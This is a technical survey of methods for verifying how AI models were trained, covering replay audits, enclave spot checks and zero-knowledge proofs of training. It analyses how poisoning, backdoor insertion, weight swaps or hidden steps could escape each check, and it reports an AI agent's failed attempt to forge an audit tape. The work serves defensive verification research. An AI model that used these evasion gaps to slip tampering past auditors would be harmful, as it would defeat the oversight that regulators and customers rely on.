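Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so every addition rounds its result and the order of additions can change a total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics card splits long sums into parts, and *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that different cards combine the parts in different orders. Every gradient contains many such sums, so the results of two honest runs gradually diverge.

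Most replay schemes allow drift up to a set tolerance, with the risks described earlier. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, remove the drift. The trainer computes at a higher precision than it needs and rounds the intermediate results. Results from two cards differ only in the last few digits, so they nearly always round to the same number. The exceptions are values close to halfway between two rounded numbers. If one card gets 0.12499 and another gets 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these borderline values, and an auditor with a different card follows the log. A sound scheme should use the log only when the auditor's own value is also borderline, because otherwise the trainer could steer the result with false entries.

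Once rounding is controlled, an honest trainer and auditor get identical weights and can compare hashes. The scheme is "optimistic" because the trainer's result stands unless an auditor disputes it. The auditor runs the same training, and both sides put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they compare hashes halfway through the run to find which half contains the first disagreement. They keep halving the range until one step is left, and whoever settles the dispute needs to rerun only that step. In a stage with 23,852 updates, the search takes about 15 comparisons.

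This covers every update, but the auditor has to repeat the entire training. The log is also large. Su and colleagues estimated that a method that records rounding decisions had 4.75 times the verification overhead of their own system and needed 1,149 times the storage. The log has to cover the computation through the whole model even when the trainer adjusts only a small part of it. Another approach is to imitate the trainer's hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA cards on an ordinary processor.

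### Replaying steps, blocks and intervals

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose checking updates during training. Their method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, suits a supervisor who worries that a developer on the team is planting a backdoor. After each update, the auditor repeats it from the same starting weights on the declared batch, but updates only the last layers. In a single update, the change to the last layers doesn't depend on whether the earlier layers also change, so the auditor's last layers should match the trainer's if the trainer used the declared batch. The auditor doesn't need to compute gradients for the earlier layers, and the check can run up to three times as fast as the training step.

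The method was tested on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a backdoor that makes a model refuse legitimate requests when a trigger appears. With 10% of a batch poisoned, the models refused 16–56% of triggered requests, and with 25% poisoned, they refused 69–88%. Checking only the final layer revealed 10% poisoning in most of the models, but in Llama-3.2-1B it revealed poisoning only when the share reached 50%. Checking a few more layers improved detection considerably. Adding up to three hidden updates on poisoned data was even easier to detect than poisoning the declared update.

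The method has to work one update at a time, because when the auditor replayed several in a row, the frozen early layers fell behind the trainer's and the comparison became less reliable. It also needs identical hardware, and it works poorly with LoRA, which doesn't adjust the layers being checked. A more serious problem for provenance is that the auditor compares only the retrained layers. The experiments tested poisoned data, which disturbs the last layers, but not direct edits to the early ones. After such an edit, the auditor would start the next check from the edited weights without verifying them. A sound version would have to compare all the weights, at least on a random sample of updates.

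*Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who send data to a cloud provider for fine-tuning and never receive the weights. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few updates. The provider stores the values at each block's boundaries: the activations passed forward between layers, the gradients passed back, and the weights and optimizer state at the start and end. It sends the customer hashes of these values. After training, the customer chooses blocks to check, and a secure enclave (an isolated part of the provider's processor that can attest to the program it runs) recomputes them. Neighbouring blocks share a boundary and therefore a hash, which links the blocks into one run starting from a base model whose hash the provider has already published.

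Blocks are necessary because an enclave is slow and has too little memory for a large model. Training the image model ViT-Large entirely inside an enclave took 211 seconds instead of 6.8. With blocks each covering 4 layers and 16 updates, recording slowed the fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B by 11%, and the enclave took about two minutes to check one block. The provider had to store 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, which would come to about 87 terabytes for a million examples.

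For Llama-3.1-8B, *Trusting What You Cannot See* calculates that checking 5% of blocks would give a 99.3% chance of catching a provider who skipped half the updates. If the provider poisoned 10% of the examples, checking 20% of all blocks would give a 36% chance of catching it. Checking 10% of the blocks that take in the data would raise the chance to 98%. Tampering with a tenth of the weights at one update is the hardest to catch because it can fit in a single block. Checking half of all blocks would then give only a 50% chance, and certainty requires checking every block.

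OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, uses a committee instead of a single verifier and compares gradients instead of weights. The provider saves its state at the end of every interval of s updates and records a Merkle root of all the saved states on a blockchain. After that, a random draw decides which intervals the committee will replay. The committee trains through each chosen interval from the recorded start to get its own end weights. It then computes one gradient at those weights and another at the provider's end weights, using the same batch, and measures the difference between the two gradients for each weight. The committee compares the percentiles of these differences with limits that were set from honest runs on ten kinds of graphics card and then tripled. OVIG checks percentiles because a single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a small share of the weights.

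Even before they were tripled, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps when the training setup stayed the same. After tripling, they rejected at most 1.1%, which happened when the experimenters applied limits from one dataset to another. OVIG caught all four kinds of shortcut the experimenters tried, such as leaving out a tenth of a batch or reusing an old gradient. They then tested an attacker who knew the limits, chose 100 predictions that the model only just got right, and pushed the model towards the wrong answers as hard as each check allowed. With no check, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-4B. Under OVIG it never succeeded, even with intervals of 2,000 updates.

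| Check applied to Qwen3-4B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Memorisation, as in proof-of-training-data | 86% |
| Distance between weights, 1 update per interval | 0% |
| Distance between weights, 2,000 updates per interval | 100% |
| OVIG, 1 or 2,000 updates per interval | 0% |

Su and colleagues recreated the rival checks for this comparison rather than running the complete systems. The attack followed one particular strategy, and OVIG does not cover tampering aimed at the optimizer state. The zeros apply only to intervals that the committee opens. In their example, a million updates make 500 intervals and a 5% audit opens 25 of them, so a provider who cheats in one interval has a 5% chance of being caught.

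OVIG therefore also requires a deposit, which the provider loses if the audit fails. If V is what the provider would gain from an undetected deviation, and p and η are the chances of rejecting a dishonest and an honest provider, the deposit has to exceed

(saved training cost + (1 − p)V) / (p − η) − payment for the job

With p = 5% and η = 0.5%, every extra dollar of V adds about $21 to the required deposit. In the example, a $493 deposit is enough to deter a provider from cutting corners. But if someone would pay a million dollars for a hidden backdoor in the model, the deposit would have to be about $21 million.

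The same 5% audit added 14.3% to the computation. Saving the state every 2,000 updates instead of after every one cut storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. But the example trains only 24.9 million of the model's four billion weights, and training all of them would need about 160 times the storage.

*ReplayAudit* takes the idea of replaying the largest updates and applies it to outsourced fine-tuning. The trainer seals a record of the loss and the size of each update, and rankings based on that record help determine which steps to replay.

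### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma move the replay onto the trainer's own machine. In their system, Training Witnesses, a checking program runs beside the training, records each update, immediately replays about 1% of them and signs the results. The records form a chain called a tape, which the verifier can read on one processor core with a constant amount of memory, without repeating any training.

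The tape opens with a record that fixes the initial weights and optimizer state, the program that computes an update, and a single-use number that identifies the attempt. For every update, the checker then does the following:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights and optimizer state before the update, and a hash of the batch.
2. It records fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state afterwards.
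3. It hashes these entries with the previous record to get a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1, and selects the update for replay if the number is at most 0.01.
4. If it has selected the update, it runs the declared program again on the same inputs. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once.

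The trainer has to commit to an update's starting and ending states before it learns whether the checker will replay that update. The checker also changes its secret key after each commitment, so the trainer can't try many versions of an update and keep one that escapes replay.

JAX and PyTorch, the two main frameworks for training, can export an update as a self-contained program with no hidden inputs. The checker stores this program so it can repeat the update exactly. It also measures the program's size, because a program big enough to contain a dataset could train the model on text that never appeared in a batch.

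#### The fingerprint of the weights

Recording all the weights after every update would make the tape far too long, so the checker multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q and hashes the smaller result. If a row has d weights, Q has d rows and l columns, where l is a set fraction of d. Changing the row by δ leaves the fingerprint the same only if

δQ = 0

Q comes from random numbers, so any l of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent. If δ had l or fewer non-zero entries, δQ would be a combination of independent rows and could not be zero. An invisible change must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights, so step 4, which compares one random weight, is more likely to find it.

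To fingerprint the data, the checker hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length. Anyone can then hash a passage and search the tape for it, which can show that a test question was absent from the recorded batches. A plain Merkle root does not allow this check to be done efficiently. Because only exact matches are found, the search would miss a reworded question.

#### What the soundness theorem gives

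The soundness theorem has the same form as the spot-check formula, but uses the worst-case chance of catching one false update instead of the checking rate. Replaying a step exposes a false update that disturbs the fingerprint or the optimizer state, so the chance of catching one such update is about 1%, the rate of replay.

The theorem also has to cover a change that leaves both of them intact. Only the comparison of one random weight can catch such a change, and the guaranteed chance of detection falls to

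0.01 × (fewest weights that an invisible change can alter) / (weights in the model)

Suppose the model has a billion weights and l is 20. An invisible change might alter only 21 weights, so the guaranteed chance of detecting it is about 1 in 5 billion. Over 23,852 such updates, the guaranteed chance of detecting at least one is still only about 1 in 200,000. The chance would rise to 0.5% per update if the change altered half of the weights, but the theorem's guarantee can't rely on this because a cheating trainer might not make such a broad change.

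The theorem gives a far stronger guarantee about the released file. The tape contains a full cryptographic hash of each released checkpoint, so the chance of substituting other weights is negligible.

#### Experiments and overheads

Liu and Sharma replaced, added and removed training sequences and let the checker replay 1% of updates. The checker detected almost every attack large enough to count as meaningful poisoning, including the additions that proof-of-training-data tends to miss. The attacks were spread evenly over the run, so these results do not apply to attackers who put all their changes into one update.

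They also tried to defeat the fingerprint on a model with 100 million parameters. They altered the model's predictions on chosen sequences while restricting the weight changes to directions that Q should not detect. The fingerprint still moved by more than the detection threshold in every case they plotted. But in exact arithmetic, changes in those directions would not move the fingerprint, so the result probably depends on rounding and may not hold for other number formats or a more careful attacker.

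The speed tests covered models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two H100 graphics cards, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. Most of the overhead comes from copying the optimizer state out of the graphics card and writing the tape, and only a small part comes from replaying 1% of updates. In a short test on the same hardware, the training loss was identical with and without the system.

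#### The obfuscated checker

The scheme works only if the trainer cannot tamper with the checker. For the soundness proof, Liu and Sharma assume a cryptographically secure link to the checker, such as a system that can prove in zero knowledge that it ran a given program. The faster version they built and timed relies on white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside an obfuscated program. They therefore measured the overhead of 1.19 times on a system with weaker security than they assumed in the proof.

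The obfuscated program runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code, or modify it without invalidating the tape. They also assume the trainer has full user-level control of the training process, but a lab controls the operating system and hardware too. Part of the checker shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call the protection there "best-effort".

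In one test, an AI agent running Kimi K3 was given the software and tried for eight hours to produce a valid but false tape, without success. No full professional security audit was commissioned. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the software would withstand a lab or an intelligence service that could spend months on the problem. Anyone who extracted the signing keys might be able to write a valid tape for training that never happened, and a verifier who only reads tapes could not detect the forgery.

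Putting the checker inside attested hardware would replace this assumption with trust in the chip's manufacturer. The verifier could also replay some updates itself, but it would then need the training data and the weights at those points.

### Access to the data and weights

Replay is hard to combine with secrecy, because whoever repeats an update needs its inputs. The systems differ in who that is:

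| System | Who sees the data | Who sees the weights | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* | The trust | The trust or a third party | One recorded run |
| Choi and colleagues | The verifier | The verifier, at every checkpoint | One run, or several datasets in sequence |
| Optimistic verifiable training | The auditor | The auditor | One run |
| Seddik and colleagues | The auditor | The auditor, at each checked update | One fine-tuning run |
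| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | The customer and the provider | The provider and its enclave | One fine-tuning run, and later answers |
| Su and colleagues | Everyone | The committee, for opened intervals | One run after pre-training |
| Liu and Sharma | The trainer, while others can get hashes | The verifier, at the start and end | One run with a fixed update program |

Choi and colleagues come closest to covering several stages of training. Their prover can train on one dataset after another, computing a new seed for each. Every dataset has to be large enough that the prover can't search through the possible data orders for a favorable one. The method does not extend to reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until the model generates it.

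The other systems would need a separate record for each stage and a check that each record starts where the previous one ends. With Training Witnesses, the verifier would have to confirm that the fine-tuning tape starts from the final weights on the pre-training tape. This is easy if the base model is public, but otherwise the lab has to show the verifier a model it may never have meant to release.

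## Zero-knowledge proofs that a training stage was carried out

A lab can use zero-knowledge proofs to show, without giving anyone the data or the weights, that it carried out a training step. Proving every step also prevents the lab from passing off a week of hidden training as one update, which a spot check could miss. The obstacle is that computing the proof of a step takes far longer than running the step.

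### One update as a set of equations

A training update takes the current weights, the optimizer state and a batch of examples, and returns new weights and a new optimizer state. The prover commits to all five and claims that the declared update program produces the two outputs from the three inputs.

A proof system can't run that program directly. It checks equations, called constraints, between hidden numbers. The prover therefore writes down every intermediate value in the update and proves that each one follows from earlier ones. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts wx from an input x. If w = 2, x = 3, the correct answer is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the prover has to satisfy four equations:

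| Phase | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | p = wx | 6 |
| Backward pass | e = p − 5 | 1 |
| Backward pass | g = ex | 3 |
| Optimizer update | w′ = w − 0.1g | 1.7 |

If the lab claims that w′ = 1.8, the last equation fails. Setting g to 2 repairs it but breaks the third equation. Every further repair moves the failure closer to the inputs, which the lab cannot change because it has committed to them.

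These equations hold even if x comes from an undeclared example, so the proof also has to show that the example is in the committed dataset and that the declared data order puts it in this batch. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers two ways to do this. With public sampling, a shared seed fixes the order, so anyone can recompute which examples belong in each batch. With private sampling, the trainer keeps the positions secret and proves only that the examples are in the dataset and respect declared quotas. The order then depends on a secret number that the trainer supplies, so a dishonest trainer could try many numbers and keep the order it likes best.

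### Arithmetic that a proof system can check

#### Fixed-point numbers

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the prover has to convert fractions first. In the default setting of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the prover multiplies each fraction by 2¹⁴ (16,384) and rounds. This turns 0.1 into 1,638 and 0.3 into 4,915. Their product, 8,050,770, has been scaled by 16,384 twice, so the prover divides by 16,384 and rounds to 491, which stands for 0.02997 instead of 0.03.

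The prover can prove the rounding, which is not itself an equation, by supplying the remainder, 6,226, and proving that 491 × 16,384 + 6,226 = 8,050,770 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 16,383.

With 14 binary places, the smallest step is about 0.00006, and any change to a weight of less than half that rounds to zero. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggests that larger models may need 20 binary places.

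Graphics cards normally train in floating point, so a lab can either train in fixed point instead, or train normally and prove a fixed-point imitation of that run, which ends in slightly different weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* allows for such differences by accepting any value within a declared error of the exact one, which brings back the tolerance problem from replay.

#### Matrix products

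Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. If a layer computes Y = XW in the forward pass, and L is the loss, the backward pass needs two more products of similar size:

∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ and ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y)

Recomputing the product C = AB of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random vector r and check that A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 50 million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ.

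The sumcheck protocol uses randomness in a similar way on matrices that stay hidden. It treats each matrix as a polynomial whose variables are the binary digits of the row and column numbers. At a random point (u, v), the prover has to show that

C(u, v) = Σ A(u, w) B(w, v)

where the sum runs over every binary string w. In each round the prover sends a short polynomial in one digit of w. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then replaces that digit with a random number. For an inner dimension of 4,096, this takes 12 rounds. At the end the verifier needs the value of each polynomial at only one point, and the prover opens those values from its commitments.

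#### Lookup tables

Sums and products can't express every operation in a language model. The activation functions between layers are curved, and softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles these with lookup tables. A public table lists every allowed input-output pair, and the prover shows that all its hidden pairs are in the table without revealing which entries it used.

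To do this, the verifier chooses a random number α, and each pair (z, y) becomes the single number z + αy. Call the prover's combined numbers sᵢ and the table's tⱼ, and let mⱼ be the number of times the prover used entry j. At another random number β, the prover proves that

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

A pair that is not in the table adds a term to the left side that nothing on the right can match, so the equation almost certainly fails.

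Softmax can have too many possible inputs for one table, so the prover splits the exponent into digits. If x = a + 256b, then e⁻ˣ = e⁻ᵃ × e⁻²⁵⁶ᵇ, and two tables of 256 entries cover 65,536 inputs. Liao and colleagues use five tables of 65,536 entries each.

#### The optimizer

AdamW, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient g, and v, the average squared gradient. It updates them and the weight W as follows:

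m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

W′ = W − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλW

Here m̂ and v̂ are the new averages, corrected for their starting values. The other symbols are settings: η is the learning rate, λ controls how fast weights shrink, ε prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade. The first two lines need only sums and products, but the third needs a square root and a division, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* handles with another table. The prover also has to commit to m and v after every step. Otherwise the trainer could edit the averages between steps and steer the next weight update.

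### Combining the steps of a run

If each step has its own proof, the verifier of a 1,000-step run has 1,000 proofs to check. Combining them recursively in pairs leaves one proof after ten levels. Each parent proof must show that both its child proofs are valid and that the first ends at the hash where the second begins.

Folding is an alternative to putting a verifier inside every parent proof, and it takes less computation. The prover takes the equations for two steps, multiplies one set by a random number and adds it to the other. If either original set has no solution, the combined set almost certainly has none. The prover adds the equations for each new step in the same way, then proves only that the final set has a solution.

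The combined proof should also state how many steps it covers. An extra pass over the declared data consists entirely of valid updates, so a verifier who checked only that each update was valid would miss it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes the step and epoch numbers in each link of its hash chain.

### The first systems

Early work on machine learning proofs mostly concerned single predictions. VeriML (2021) covered training. The service provider committed to its intermediate states and then proved a random sample of the iterations. Liao and colleagues note that VeriML handled only linear models and shallow networks. In 2023, Garg and colleagues published proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls these the first practical proofs of training.

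Three later systems handled deep networks. Sun and Zhang's zkDL arranged the forward and backward passes so that much of the proving could run in parallel. Liao and colleagues report that proving one "epoch" of training took under a minute for an image model with tens of millions of parameters. They also use "epoch" for an update on one batch, so the figure may describe a single update. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), added recursion across updates. ZkAudit (2024) proved training so that an outsider could later ask questions about the hidden data and model.

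Liang and colleagues compare the costs of three of these systems:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 seconds, plus 3,690 for commitments |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per update |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per update, plus 218 for commitments |

At Kaizen's rate, it would take about eight months to prove a run with as many updates as the OLMo stage (23,852) on a model with a hundredth of the OLMo model's parameters.

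### VeriLoRA

VeriLoRA applies these methods to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It is practical at that size because LoRA leaves the original weights W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer uses W + BA. Liao and colleagues apply LoRA only to the value projection, one of the matrices in each attention layer.

The prover commits to the base weights and to the starting A and B. For each batch, it then proves three phases:

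1. In the forward pass, every layer's output follows from its input, with sumcheck for the matrix products and tables for softmax and the activation function.
2. In the backward pass, the gradient G of the loss with respect to W + BA follows from the forward values, and the gradients for B and A are GAᵀ and BᵀG.
3. In the update, each new matrix equals the old one minus the learning rate times its gradient. This is plain gradient descent, so the proof doesn't need AdamW's square roots or running averages.

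Liao and colleagues measured the time for one update on a single A100 graphics card, with one example in the batch:

| Model | Commitments | Proof of one update | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 156 seconds | 122 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| OPT 13B | 554 seconds | 249 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

The paper describes proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than training. For the 3B model, an update without a proof took 0.89 seconds, and the proof took about 137 times as long, which is closer to two orders of magnitude. Adding the time for commitments raises the ratio to about 310, but the lab has to commit to the frozen base weights only once.

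At 249 seconds per update, proving a 1,000-step fine-tune of the 13B model would take 69 hours on one card, or about $140 at $2 per hour. Real fine-tuning uses larger batches. With 64 examples per batch, and assuming proving time grows in proportion, the same run would need about 4,400 card-hours, which is about six months on one card and $9,000. Once the lab has recorded the training, it can prove the steps in parallel, so with a few hundred cards it could finish in a day. These totals are extrapolations, since the experiments timed only single updates. VeriLoRA leaves the step proofs separate, so checking 1,000 of them would take the verifier about an hour.

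Pre-training is far larger. The OLMo stage contains about 12.2 million chunks of text. VeriLoRA takes 122 seconds per example on its 3B model. If each chunk took that long, proving the OLMo stage would take about 47 years on one card. The OLMo model is smaller, but its pre-training updates all the weights, while VeriLoRA covers training that updates only a few thin matrices.

VeriLoRA draws each batch from "the training dataset" but does not describe a commitment to that dataset or a check on which examples the trainer picked. A lab could therefore train on an undeclared example and still prove that it computed the update correctly. To serve as evidence of provenance, VeriLoRA would need the dataset and sampling checks described above.

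The other weakness is that the published gradient formula omits a term. Each layer adds its input directly to its output, and this direct path should contribute its own term to the gradient. If the software follows the formula, a valid proof certifies a different update from the one standard LoRA training performs.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, describes a more complete design for LoRA, with a committed dataset, AdamW and recursion. It reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes under 200 milliseconds to verify. Its experimental set-up does not name the base model or the specific proof system. Proving time depends heavily on both, so readers cannot reproduce these figures from the set-up or tell whether the system is faster than VeriLoRA.

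### Path proofs and checkpoint proofs

A path proof shows that a chain of declared updates leads from the starting weights to the final ones. If it covers every update, an inserted step would have to appear as an update that breaks the rules, and the proof system would reject it. A checkpoint proof shows only that the finished weights have some property. It can take far less computation because the work doesn't grow with the length of training, but it doesn't cover the updates, so it can't show that none were inserted.

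Liang and colleagues state that their system, zkLLMPoT, leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer. It is in effect a proof of inference followed by a scoring step. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses test sequences, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then runs the model on the sequences and proves the resulting loss, or another score agreed beforehand. The auditor accepts if the score falls in an agreed range.

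Liang and colleagues estimate that proving the whole audit takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, and estimated some of the times for non-linear operations from fitted curves. They did not time a complete proof for a real model.

Suppose the lab inserts a short fine-tune that adds a backdoor. It commits to the backdoored weights, and the auditor sends sequences that don't contain the trigger. The model behaves normally, its score falls in the range, and the proof is valid because the committed model did get that score. A larger insertion might visibly change the score. Liang and colleagues cite a fine-tune on specialist text that lowered the loss on that text from 1.32 to 0.99 and raised it on general text from 1.19 to 1.63. To notice such a change,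 the auditor would need to know what score the declared training should have produced. Many training histories can also lead to the same score.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses a model's origin more directly. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset, including a root hash of the records. The model provider fine-tunes a base model W₀ into W and commits to the difference ΔW = W − W₀. The provider then derives a list of random-looking numbers v from the secret randomness in its commitments to the description and the signature, and computes the inner product ⟨ΔW, v⟩. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two models, that the inner product is correct, and that the proof belongs to a particular question and answer.

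None of these facts depends on how the provider obtained ΔW. Suppose a model has two weights and v = (2, 5). If training on the signed dataset changes the weights by (3, −1), the inner product of that change with v is 1. If training on something else changes them by (7, 4), it is 34. The provider can commit to 34 and give a valid proof that it is the correct inner product. The proof therefore doesn't show that the provider used the signed dataset at all, or that it did no extra training.

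Namazi and colleagues claim that a valid proof implies the dataset influenced the model, but their formal definition of a forgery covers only a proof that uses a description the authority never signed. A provider who holds a signed description but trains on other data does not commit a forgery under that definition.

The system is fast because it skips the training. The prover took 1.45 seconds on a laptop for a model with 32 layers, although the paper's text gives the time as under a second. The reported times for 8, 16 and 32 layers with one dataset are also identical to those for one, two and three datasets with 8 layers, so at least one set is probably wrong.

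Succinct model difference proofs, which prove a limit on how far a stage moved the weights, also cover only the weights before and after the stage. A lab can use any of these proofs to support a claim about the finished model, but it needs a path proof to rule out an undeclared step.

### A design for frontier pre-training

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to get evidence about the training path without proving all of it. Their design combines zero-knowledge proofs with spot checks, as VeriML did, and adds an independent record of the network traffic between the training computers. They have not built the full system. Their example calculations use the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

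#### The protocol

1. Before training, the trainer publishes one hash that commits to the training specification, the dataset and W₀. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one full update on them, starting from W₀, and proves that it followed the specification. The designers call this the genesis proof. It shows that the committed files really can work together as a training run.
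3. At every step, the trainer computes Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in each layer and adds them to a hash chain. It also commits to the weights.
4. Devices on the cables between the computers, called network taps, hash the traffic as it passes.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual values to check.
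6. The trainer reruns the chosen steps and proves that the results match its commitments, the specification and the recorded traffic.

The taps guard against invented records, because the committed values must also match data that crossed the cables at the time. The strongest version uses a passive device that the auditor owns. A version that is easier to deploy uses programmable network cards that sign the data they observe, but this requires trust in the cards' maker. Neither version covers traffic between graphics cards inside the same computer.

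The trainer can keep the specification secret and show the auditor only its hash. The auditor then learns that training followed one fixed specification, but not whether it was the declared one. The trainer can also make public claims about the run, such as a limit on total computation or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase, and prove them against the hidden specification.

#### Proving floating-point arithmetic

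Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the proof to cover the floating-point calculation that the graphics card performed, including its rounding. The random-vector check for matrix products doesn't work here, because its two sides add numbers in different orders and can round differently even when the trainer is honest. The checker therefore has to recompute values in the declared order, which takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

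Checking one attention matrix product in one layer this way would take about 50 trillion constraints. The design therefore checks only 4,605 random entries of each product, so an entire update, including the forward and backward passes, takes about 26 trillion constraints. If at least 1% of a product's entries are wrong, the chance that the check misses all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰.

Smaller changes are easier to miss. One of Llama's feed-forward matrices has 872 million weights. If a trainer altered 87,000 of them outside the declared update, and the checker sampled that update at the same rate, it would miss the change 63% of the time, even when the auditor had chosen the right step and matrix. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm guarantee for changes to fewer than 1% of entries.

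#### Estimated and measured costs

The headline estimate is that training would cost 2–10% more, with a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. The designers expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years. Only one of the main cost figures is a measurement:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% slower | Measured on a 7B model with eight H100 cards |
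| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for software faster than the version tested |
| Storing weights from the last 100 steps | 81 terabytes, under 0.1% of the budget | Calculated |
| Proving one full update | $14,000, or 7 hours on 1,024 cards | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| All challenges in a 100,000-step run | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimated |

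Forcing the cards to add numbers in a fixed order caused the measured slowdown, which grew from 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. The test didn't include tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several cards and is common in the largest runs. The available settings for making tensor parallelism's communication repeatable cut bandwidth by 64% or 89%, so the designers propose writing new software to avoid that loss.

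The hashing estimate also seems incomplete. It includes about 35 gigabytes of intermediate values per step, but the security argument also depends on commitments to the weights and optimizer state, and the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their overhead with an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000-fold. The new design assumes that one card can prove about 11,000 multiplications per second, while the same card performs more than a hundred trillion per second in training. Proving all of them at that speed would take roughly ten billion times as long as the training, so the design's lower overhead does not come from a matching increase in proving speed.

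The plan saves money by proving only a tiny part of the run. Even with only 4,605 entries checked in most products, a full proof of one update costs $14,000, compared with about $1,000 to perform the update. Proving all 100,000 updates would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The $326,000 plan covers full proofs of ten updates and about 10,600 smaller challenges, most of which test a single operation.

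#### Insertions that could still pass

Like replay, this design checks only a sample of steps, so it can miss tampering confined to a few of them. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor fully checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every false one is about 0.004%. If the trainer has hidden everything in one step out of 100,000, the same 1,000 checks, which cost $14 million, have only a 1% chance of catching it. Ten full checks would have a 0.01% chance, plus whatever the smaller challenges add.

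If a lab runs extra updates on the monitored computers, the taps will show the auditor more exchanges between machines than the record contains. But the lab could train a copy of the model elsewhere and swap in the result during one recorded step. The number of exchanges would still match the record, and only a challenge to that step could reveal the swap.

Large amounts of undeclared data are also easy to find. If the lab trains on α times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks the inputs of Q random steps, the chance of detection is

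1 − α^(−Q)

Two checks give a 99% chance of catching training that used ten times the declared data, and 49 checks give the same chance of catching training that used 10% more than declared. This suits a regulator who wants to enforce a limit on training computation. So few checks would rarely find a few malicious documents confined to one step.

The basic design doesn't check the initial weights either, because the genesis proof only shows that the update was computed correctly from whatever W₀ the lab chose. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a proof of the initial weights among possible upgrades that are not yet ready to deploy.

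Random challenges at the end of training also conflict with keeping only the last 100 steps. To answer a challenge about any of 100,000 steps, the trainer would have to store 81 petabytes of weights or regenerate any deleted weights exactly from saved checkpoints. The designers suggest auditing each window of steps before the trainer deletes it, but their security bound doesn't cover that version.

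#### Open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done for a full language model. Their first target is a transformer with a million parameters, and they say that a fundamental obstacle at that scale would mean redesigning the protocol.

Hardware faults are another problem, because a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong result without reporting it. Such an error could make an honest trainer fail a challenge, or give a dishonest trainer an excuse for a deliberate change.

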